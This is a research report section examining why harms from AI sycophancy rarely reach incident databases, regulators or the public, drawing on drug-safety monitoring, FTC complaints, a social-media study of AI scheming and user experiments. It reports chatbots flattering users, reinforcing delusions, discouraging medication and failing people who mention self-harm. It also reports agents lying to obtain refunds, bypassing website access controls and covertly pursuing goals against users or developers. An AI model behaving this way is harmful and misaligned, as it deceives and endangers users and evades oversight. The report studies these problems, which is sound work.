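The true ratio and the ratio calculated from the reports are both 4, although between 90% and 99% of the cases in each row are missing from the reports. If people enjoy X so much that they report dependence on it only a fifth as often, the 40 reports shrink to 8 and the ratio falls to 0.8. X then seems slightly better than the other drugs, even though it has the worst dependence problem. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading a low ratio as a sign that a drug protects people, because it may reflect under-reporting.

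Masking can hide a harm even when people report it normally. Because the ratio compares a drug with everything else in the database, a well-known side effect of one drug can make the same side effect of another look unremarkable. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug concern bleeding, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is about 2. If the database also holds 5,000 reports about blood thinners, 2,000 of them about bleeding, the ratio drops to about 0.7. Analysts who suspect masking repeat the calculation without the reports about the better-known drug.

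The same ratio could in principle compare chatbots. It would correct for a company whose customers complain about everything and for a general reluctance to report flattery, but not for one chatbot's flattery being unusually convincing, because that would lower reports of flattery for that chatbot alone. If every chatbot flattered its users equally, all the ratios would be close to 1 however much harm the flattery did.

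Voluntary reports are also poor at revealing harms that often have other causes. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend health records over voluntary reports for studying heart disease and cancer, because doctors seldom suspect a drug of causing diseases that many people get without taking it. Businesses also often fail without a chatbot's encouragement, so owners may not suspect the chatbot when theirs does.

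### Drugs that people enjoy

The closest medical parallel to AI misbehaviour that pleases the user is a drug that people take because they like its effects. France monitors such drugs through a network of 13 centres, separate from its ordinary system for side effects. The network covers abuse of and dependence on both medicines and illegal drugs, and French law requires health professionals to report cases to it. Guerlais, Aquizerate and colleagues (2023), in *Nitrous oxide*, explain that doctors tend to report cases they consider serious or unusual, so the number of reports does not show how many people use a drug.

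The legal duty to report has not ended underreporting. Gentile, Lapeyre-Mestre and Micallef (2020), in *Combatting the misuse of benzodiazepines and related Z drugs*, call spontaneous reporting "notoriously insufficient" for the misuse of these sedatives, despite repeated campaigns to encourage it. The duty also has no effect if the user never sees a doctor.

The network therefore also runs surveys. The French medicines agency, ANSM, lists programmes that examine suspicious prescriptions and drug-related deaths in *Résultats d'enquêtes pharmacodépendance-addictovigilance*. Another programme, OPPIDUM, questions drug users directly. It has run every October since 1995 and now includes about 5,000 patients a year at some 700 treatment facilities, according to *Psychoactive prescription drug use and misuse in patients on opioid agonist treatment*. Patients answer an anonymous questionnaire about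 every drug they took in the past week, including the dose, how they obtained it and whether they had withdrawal symptoms.

Alhamidi, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) found in *Factors Associated With Cocaine Use Disorder* that 28% of the 25,836 patients surveyed from 2019 to 2023 used cocaine. About a quarter of the cocaine users they analysed showed no abuse or dependence, so there would have been no reason to report their cocaine use to the network.

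*Monitoring of new psychoactive substances in France* (Autellet, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) compares voluntary reports with survey results for new synthetic drugs that imitate illegal ones. Reports rose from 5 in 2009 to 726 in 2024, but reports alone could not show whether more people were taking these drugs or doctors were just paying more attention to them. In the OPPIDUM survey, the share of patients using them also rose, from 0.3% in 2016 to 1.7% in 2024. Over that period, average growth was similar in the two sources, at about 22% a year for the drugs' share of all reports and 17% a year for their share of patients. The survey showed its sharpest rise before 2018, while reports grew steadily throughout. Voluntary reports had reflected a real trend, though they could not give its size.

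OPPIDUM has its own selection bias, because it includes only people in contact with treatment services who agree to take part. To reach others, the network's centre in Nantes and several local organisations interviewed people at 13 music festivals in western France between July 2017 and July 2018. *First results of the French OCTOPUS survey among festival attendees* (Istvan, Bresdin and colleagues, 2023) explains that official reports cover only users who enter the health system and only cases of abuse or dependence. Volunteers trained in addiction care approached festival-goers at random and questioned them face to face, before one in the morning. Of the 383 people who took part, 82% had used a drug other than alcohol or tobacco in the past year, and nearly half had taken ecstasy.

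*Cannabis use and dependence among festival attendees* (Chaaban, Istvan and colleagues, 2024) used the same interviews, with 383 people from one small part of France, to look for harm. The interviewers could assess 194 people who used cannabis at least once a month, and 123 of them (63%) met the criteria for dependence, which required at least three of seven symptoms. About 40% described social or health problems from their use. By comparison, the network received 2,217 reports about harm from recreational cannabis in the whole of France between 2012 and 2017, and only a minority concerned dependence.

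The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because an interviewer with a checklist will count milder cases than a doctor deciding whether to file a report, and festival-goers are not typical of the French population. The survey also doesn't isolate the effect of pleasure. Cannabis is illegal in France, and most of these users were young and healthy and had little reason to see a doctor, so many would have gone unreported even if they had disliked the drug.

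They were also less contented than a user who believes a chatbot's praise. Most of those who took cannabis did so to calm themselves, but 63% of the regular users persistently wanted to cut down or had tried and failed. They knew what they were taking and what it was doing to them, so an interviewer could find out just by asking.

Harm from a drug can be reported even when people enjoy taking it. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is popular at parties, yet Guerlais and colleagues counted 37 reports about it in 2019 and 338 in 2021. Three quarters of the reports they analysed involved neurological problems, such as numbness, difficulty walking or damage to the spinal cord. Patients with these symptoms go to a doctor, who may report the case whether or not the patient enjoyed the gas. Opioid painkillers are another example. *Pharmacovigilance Signals of the Opioid Epidemic over 10 Years* examined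 almost 147,000 side-effect reports in European and US databases and found signs of abuse and dependence. The abuse concerns were mostly about fentanyl and oxycodone.

Voluntary reporting seems to work less well when people take a drug to perform better at work or in their studies. *Sensitivity of Quantitative Signal Detection in Regards to Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* found that voluntary reports could identify drugs with a known risk of abuse but had limited sensitivity to this kind of use. Dementia drugs, which some healthy people take in the hope of thinking more clearly, gave no signal of abuse. The data did not show whether few people used them in this way or few cases reached the database.

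### Limits of the medical analogy

The 94% figure does not apply to AI. It describes side effects that researchers could find by examining patients or their records. Many of these have a clinical endpoint, such as a failed kidney, an abnormal blood test or a death, and doctors can often agree on whether it has occurred even if they disagree about its cause. Bad advice that a user followed happily may have no such endpoint. Reviewers would first have to agree on whether the advice was bad, and then on whether it changed what the user did.

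Medicine also has professionals who see injured users and can report the harm. Nitrous oxide reports increased because injured users went to doctors who had a legal duty to report. A person who loses their savings on a chatbot's advice may tell a bank or a relative, but neither has a comparable duty or a form for reporting it. In this respect, under-reporting could be worse for AI than for drugs.

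AI is easier to study in another respect, because AI systems can log the whole exchange and a trigger tool could search that log. A hospital chart contains only what the staff noticed and wrote down, so Classen and colleagues regarded their own count as a minimum. But a chat log usually ends with the conversation, so it may not show whether the user ever invested in the business, whereas a hospital chart may show that a patient bled after taking a drug.

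## What incident databases, complaints, public posts and legal reports contain

AI companies keep their chat logs private, so outsiders mostly rely on what somebody has chosen to make public: news stories collected in databases, complaints to regulators and posts on social media. The law now also requires some companies to report incidents to the authorities.

### Who fills the databases

When Mengesha and colleagues examined the two main databases in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the difference in size comes from how each collects its material. The OECD buys clusters of news articles, and language models classify them as incidents, hazards or neither. The software looks at four days of news at a time, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can create a second entry for the same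 event.

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit material and on human editors to check it. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from only 123 named contributors, and the rest were anonymous. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most contributors had submitted a single report while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors of the database. Some contributors widen the search by setting up keyword alerts or translating foreign articles, but they still mostly search the news.

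### How sycophancy enters the databases

The AI Incident Database tends to record sycophancy when it leads to an outcome that a reporter or a court can identify. Its *GPT-4o* page covers a ChatGPT model with a reputation for flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing one version of the model three days after its release in April 2025, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The database page lists several suicides, a suicide attempt, a pastor whom ChatGPT allegedly discouraged from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism, and a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly guided her in reducing her seizure medication. Several of these entries rest on allegations in lawsuits.

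One entry is close to the example of the hopeless business plan. ChatGPT allegedly advised a Danish tenant to withhold his rent and reinforced false claims about his business before his eviction. If he had lost his savings but not been evicted, journalists might not have reported the case.

Entries also differ enormously in scale. One in the AI Incident Database concerns Jacob Irwin, who was treated in hospital after manic episodes, and is based on one newspaper article. *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users* combines several people's cases. A third entry has no individual victim and is based on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week may show signs of mania or psychosis. The database counts each of the three as one incident.

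The OECD's monitor contains entries about individuals. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) describes a Toronto man who spent 300 hours over 21 days discussing a nonexistent mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT, which repeatedly encouraged him. But the monitor also records news about research as incidents. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) covers a study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. In OECD's *AI Sycophancy and Rising Vulnerabilities Lead to Social and Cybersecurity Harms*, the monitor's software combined a Stanford study of sycophancy and an unrelated company report on cybersecurity into one incident.

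OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tested five chatbots with simulated cases of psychosis. There were no patients to harm, yet the OECD's automatically generated explanation states that use of the chatbot Grok had directly led to harm.

Entries based on research or news coverage do include satisfied users, since a researcher can find sycophancy in a conversation that the user enjoyed. However, the number of these entries depends on how often researchers publish and newspapers cover the subject, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed, or even how many events occurred.

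### The self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to compare the databases with an outside figure. They estimated how many conversations each year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so they calculated it from three others.

They first estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the share of its users in the US. This gave about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's October 2025 figure that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's reply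 was undesirable. They put this at roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For a typical week in January 2024, this gives

34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000 conversations,

and for a week in December 2025

243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000 conversations.

The weekly number was therefore almost the same at the end as at the start, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. The total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024, because the number of users grew quickly for months before the replies improved.

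| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

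The other six entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were three safety tests and three general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Mengesha and colleagues reduced 77 entries in the OECD's monitor to three cases by removing repeats and stories about chatbots in general.

The databases record events in which somebody alleges harm, whereas the estimate counts conversations, several of which may involve the same person. Dividing six by 4 million therefore does not give a reporting rate.

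The estimate is also rough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT on what it called challenging conversations, so ChatGPT may have done better in ordinary ones. The 0.15% figure dates from late 2025 and describes only ChatGPT, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years and to every chatbot. They allowed for an error of about a factor of two in either direction.

The change between the two years is more informative. Conversations about self-harm roughly tripled and undesirable replies rose about 1.7-fold, so the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Over the same period, matching entries rose sixfold in the AI Incident Database and nearly tenfold in the OECD's monitor. Dividing those entries by the number of conversations would have made chatbots look at least twice as dangerous as before. The numbers in the databases are small. The estimates are also uncertain, and when Mengesha and colleagues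 allowed for this, only 59% of their simulations showed risk falling as use grew. Still, the most likely explanation for the gap between the two trends is that lawsuits and press coverage raised the share of cases that became public.

A suicide that results from a chatbot's agreeableness is more likely to be reported than milder harms, because relatives may look through the messages and go to court. Even if a larger share of these suicides is now recorded, the same may not be true of milder harms.

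### Slow harms and visible victims

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives a wider view of which harms become public. It covers 1,331 incidents involving children, which researchers coded by hand. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (another public collection of AI incidents) and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents. In one of them, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into nude images. The app gave its users what they wanted, and the girls in the pictures had never used it. Many such cases are still recorded, because victims can report a harm that pleases the user if they can see it and know roughly how it came about. A shop that receives a plausible false refund claim is much less able to recognise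 the harm or its cause.

Harm that builds up gradually is harder to find in the figures, partly because each incident received only one code for harm to the individual. A fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, and the researchers coded the harm as loss of life. The attachment that preceded his death appears only in a separate list of causes, under excessive reliance or misleadingly human-like design. That category was the main cause in 146 incidents, although the researchers call these codes provisional because annotators agreed only moderately on them. They also point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule.

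Some gradual and enjoyable harms do get reported. Addiction or compulsive use was the most frequent psychological harm in the collection, with 79 incidents, ahead of self-harm with 69. Litigation over compulsive use of social media may account for some of the 79. The researchers warn against treating the ranking as a measure of how often children experience each harm.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

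Complaints to regulators might come from a wider range of people than news stories do, because they don't have to interest a journalist. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year when Gizmodo obtained them through a public records request for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide by then. Many of the complaints were about ordinary problems, such as a subscription that was difficult to cancel or feeding advice that made a puppy ill.

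Gizmodo published a selection of the complaints about mental health, which suggest that contented users complain once they begin to doubt what the chatbot told them. A user in Florida described being drawn into what felt like therapy and spiritual guidance, and complained after realising that the whole experience was synthetic. A user in Washington state had asked ChatGPT to confirm that they were not hallucinating. It reassured them repeatedly during a 57-minute exchange, then told them that its reassurances might have been hallucinations. The complaint is largely about this reversal. There is no way to know how many people received similar reassurance and never had reason to doubt it.

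One complaint came from someone other than the user. In March 2025 a woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. He had been using her computer, which may be how she knew. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. Her complaint shows that relatives can report a harm that the user does not recognise, but she had to see the conversation, or at least have a good idea of its contents, and be persistent enough to find a government agency.

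Complainants sometimes cite a chatbot's admissions as evidence. One told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive. In Jacob Irwin's case, ChatGPT reportedly acknowledged its part in his crisis when his mother questioned it. These admissions are weak evidence, since a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may also agree when they accuse it of wrongdoing. Gizmodo could not verify the FTC complaints because the agency had removed identifying details.

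A regulator who measured sycophancy by counting complaints could see the number rise just after a company had reduced it. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* draws on a separate request, which produced about 200 complaints against several AI companies. Some came from people who were upset that OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away. One person reported uncontrollable shaking and being unable to eat after the abrupt removal of "AI partners". Another considered its successor, GPT-5, much less empathetic. Their distress may have been real, and suddenly withdrawing something people depend on can itself be a harm.

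### Posts by people who noticed something

People can post on social media without going through an editor or a regulator. For *Scheming in the wild*, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflicted with those of their users or developers. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and either used a term for covert or disobedient behaviour or expressed a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear.

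This produced 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. An inexpensive language model discarded almost 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A more capable model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

They acknowledge that people can fake screenshots or exaggerate, and that the merging may have combined separate incidents or counted one twice. To limit false alarms, they told the model to prefer a mundane explanation when in doubt. They found no clear case of a model giving a false account of its reasoning, and suggest that users may not notice this outside a laboratory.

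The search terms create a further gap. A user who is delighted that an agent lied to a shop on their behalf is less likely to express shock or fear, so the search would probably miss the post unless it contained a term for covert behaviour. The definition of misbehaviour, which covers actions that go against the user's intentions or company policy, also fits such a case poorly, because a lie that gets the user a refund may go against only the policy.

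Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. The researchers think real misbehaviour may have increased, through changes in the models or wider use of agents, but accept that people may also have paid more attention to it and posted better evidence.

The Reddit study by Noshin and colleagues relates more closely to flattery because it describes how people noticed it. Some recognised stock phrases, such as praise for an excellent question. Others tested the chatbot on subjects they already knew, compared its answers with another chatbot's, or asked the same question in different ways and saw its answers change. All of these methods except spotting stock phrases require the user to be suspicious already or to know the answer, and people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a contract usually ask because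 they don't know the answer.

The study is also evidence against the idea that users who notice flattery will report it. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable. Other users skipped over the compliments, switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. These users treated flattery as a product fault to work around or avoid. None of the responses that Noshin and colleagues describe involves telling a regulator or an incident database, and the closest thing to a report was a post on Reddit.

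Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so their sample probably leaves out people who took the praise at face value and wrote only that ChatGPT had given them great advice. Only about 0.26% of users raised the concern that flattery inflates people's view of themselves. The comment that illustrates this concern is about other people, whom ChatGPT had supposedly convinced they were geniuses.

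### What companies must report by law

A legal duty could in principle bypass the user altogether. The table below compares the main duties as Mengesha and colleagues summarise them.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or deploy them | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that provide them | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
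| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced AI | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced AI | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

False praise for a business plan would almost certainly not qualify under either American law, even if the user lost everything, because these laws cover catastrophes far larger than the loss of one person's savings. A lie to obtain a refund would not qualify either. The hardest case to classify is an agent that gets around a website's access controls to collect prices, which somewhat resembles both a security breach and a loss of control. But a single intrusion with minor consequences is probably far below the threshold.

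The EU's reporting duty covers only serious incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards, so lost savings and small frauds are unlikely to meet it. A suicide after months of validation from a chatbot is more likely to meet it, but may well reach a court or a newspaper anyway. The duty therefore adds least where the public record is already weakest. The deadlines, which *Scheming in the wild* gives as between 2 and 15 days, also don't help when the company never hears about an incident.

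Another, more promising part of the EU's rules requires providers of high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models to collect and analyse data on how these perform after release. This resembles active surveillance more than incident reporting does. However, neither the AI Act nor its accompanying code of practice specifies a method of analysis, so companies have considerable freedom to decide whether to look for harm among satisfied users.

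H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that it would start with voluntary measures.

### Why companies do not share what they know

The companies that run AI systems have the best information about how those systems fail, and the AI Incident Database's founders hoped they would contribute. Few have, and by March 2025 only 48 of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined had an official response on file.

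McGregor, who founded the database, blames liability law. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and the opposing lawyers would ask to see a company's own candid account of how its product hurt someone. The risk has become more concrete since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor thinks governments also hesitate to collect data on harms because doing so exposes powerful companies to lawsuits, whereas collecting data on security weaknesses helps companies as well as the public.

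Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which describe problems without using the word "harm". He recommends that in-house lawyers help turn this knowledge into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would add little to the public record. Complaints make up a large part of this material, so it would contain few of the failures that please users.

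A company's fear of liability should be strongest when harmful misbehaviour pleases the user. Searching the logs could then create the first written evidence of a harm that nobody outside the company suspects, not even the person who suffered it. If a user has already complained, the company gains little legal protection by not investigating.

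## Experiments on whether people notice flattery and object to it

Experimenters don't have to wait for complaints, because they write the chatbot's instructions and so know which version is sycophantic. They can also question every user, including those who were delighted with the chatbot.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with human advice from professional columnists and popular Reddit answers. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly affirmed the user's action, explicitly declined to affirm it, or did neither.

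The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Among replies that took a clear side, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time. The models did so between 77% and 94% of the time, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. Their average was about 87%, which is 48 points above the human figure and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would have put them at only 58%.

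However, most replies from both humans and models took no clear side. Including these, the preprint's counts show that humans explicitly affirmed the user in about 12% of replies and models in about 25%. This narrows the gap to 13 percentage points, and two of the 11 models no longer exceed the human rate.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed 47% of these on average, but individual models ranged from 22% to 71%, and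 this set had no human comparison. The headline figure of 49 appears to be the average across the three sets. All the tests took place between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### What one exchange did to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a single reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In one of these two, the researchers also varied whether they said the reply came from an AI or a human. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot was sycophantic.

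| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The researchers also asked people to write to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

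Participants liked the sycophantic replies that had this effect, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence on them.

In the preprint's written reflections, 7% of people who had received sycophantic replies described the AI as objective or unbiased, against 8% of those who had received critical ones. Unconditional support did not make people noticeably less likely to call the AI fair. This is only a hint about whether they noticed the flattery, because nobody had asked them about objectivity, and the other 93% may or may not have seen a bias.

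An important weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattering responses with critical ones. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot because the critical one had judged them unfairly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

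*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results do not contradict each other. Still, criticism may have made people in their study more willing to apologise, which could account for part of the difference they found.

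### Which chatbot people choose

In another experiment from the same paper, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. The chatbots had no labels and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

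Compared with people who chose the challenging chatbot, those who chose the validating one were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Such a preference doesn't show that the flattery went unnoticed, since some people may have recognised the validation and wanted it.

The other 45.4% preferred one of the alternatives, and those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. So a substantial minority does not want a flattering chatbot. If these people are also the ones who complain, complaints would poorly represent how the majority reacts.

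A longer experiment in the paper followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots, and the rest used none. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the other users did and felt more inclined to follow its advice. About 16% of chatbot users did not finish all 12 sessions, but the share did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. Dropping out is a mild form of objection, though the researchers were paying people to stay.

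By the end of the experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7. No user could notice such a small difference in their own life or trace it to a chatbot. The researchers could see it only by comparing groups, so even observant users who were willing to report harm would have had nothing to report.

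### Accuracy and approval

People might approve of a sycophantic chatbot because it is also more useful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined this with four versions of one language model. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the mildly sycophantic version to express disagreement very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to put agreement ahead of the facts.

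All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed greatly on a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and rated it on five-point scales. The table shows the ratings relative to the objective version, after statistical adjustment.

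| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version received the lowest ratings, and people trusted it about half a point less than the default version. Ratings for the default and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, even though accuracy under pressure fell from about 60% in the default version to 9% in the strongly sycophantic one. This second result is even more relevant to reporting, because a company that watched only these ratings would have missed the drop in accuracy.

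Naveed and Fain do not conclude that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. A chatbot has fewer chances to be plainly wrong when discussing opinions on plastics or a four-day week than when answering factual questions. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, not just its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed. In a further task, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so users would have had no measurable damage from flattery to report.

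### When more flattery is less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found evidence that people don't always want more flattery. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

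Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker. Their answer about using it again could determine whether they got the same chatbot for a later decision.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, which helps reconcile these results with the others. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may be close to the level of validation that users like best. Naveed and Fain similarly found that people rated the default version above the objective one, but that extra sycophancy did not raise ratings further. Dissatisfaction may therefore limit extreme flattery but not the ordinary amount. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that their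 ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. They found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

The experiment also suggests that ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than critics expect. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already favoured. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made people's decisions slightly more accurate. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence but did not leave people further apart than if they had used no chatbot.

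The likely reason is that even a biased adviser passes on facts and some counterarguments, and users may correct for the bias. If so, many sycophantic conversations are missing from incident databases because they did no harm. This explanation fits investment and forecasting tasks better than advice about a quarrel with a partner, where the user gives only one side and the chatbot has few facts to add.

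### Whether people notice

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides the best evidence that people can recognise flattery. To develop a questionnaire for measuring it, the researchers had 291 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot that had been told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's views. Readers then rated 16 statements about the chatbot, such as that it "showed excessive flattery" or supported the user's viewpoint, and the researchers kept eight for the final questionnaire.

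On a scale from 1 to 5, the sycophantic chatbot averaged 4.09 and the challenging one 2.70. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. It was 2.32, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the sycophantic chatbot's average would be higher than about 99% of the challenging one's ratings. A repeat with 295 other people and different conversations produced a smaller but still very large effect of about 1.6.

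These readers had several advantages over an ordinary user. They were reading someone else's conversation, so the praise was not about them. They knew from the questionnaire what to look for, and the two chatbots had nearly opposite instructions. The result shows that people can recognise strong sycophancy in someone else's conversation when asked to judge it, but not how often they notice it in their own.

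In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other corrected them.

Students achieved worse results with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more time following unhelpful advice. Their understanding of the task improved significantly only with the other chatbot. Even so, they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When an interviewer asked whether the chatbots had differed, only seven of the 24 students described the sycophancy, while five mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting, and 12 said they had noticed nothing. Because the sample is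 so small, this result is compatible with a true share from about 13% to 51%.

Ordinary users would probably do worse than these students, who had used two chatbots in quick succession and were asked directly about the difference. Someone with a single chatbot has to arrange the comparison themselves. Some Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues did this by posing as a different person to see whether ChatGPT would change its answer.

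In the interviews, several students had noticed a difference but put it down to their own questions. One thought they had done badly with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Students who blame themselves have noticed the harm and may be unhappy about it, but they have no reason to report the chatbot.

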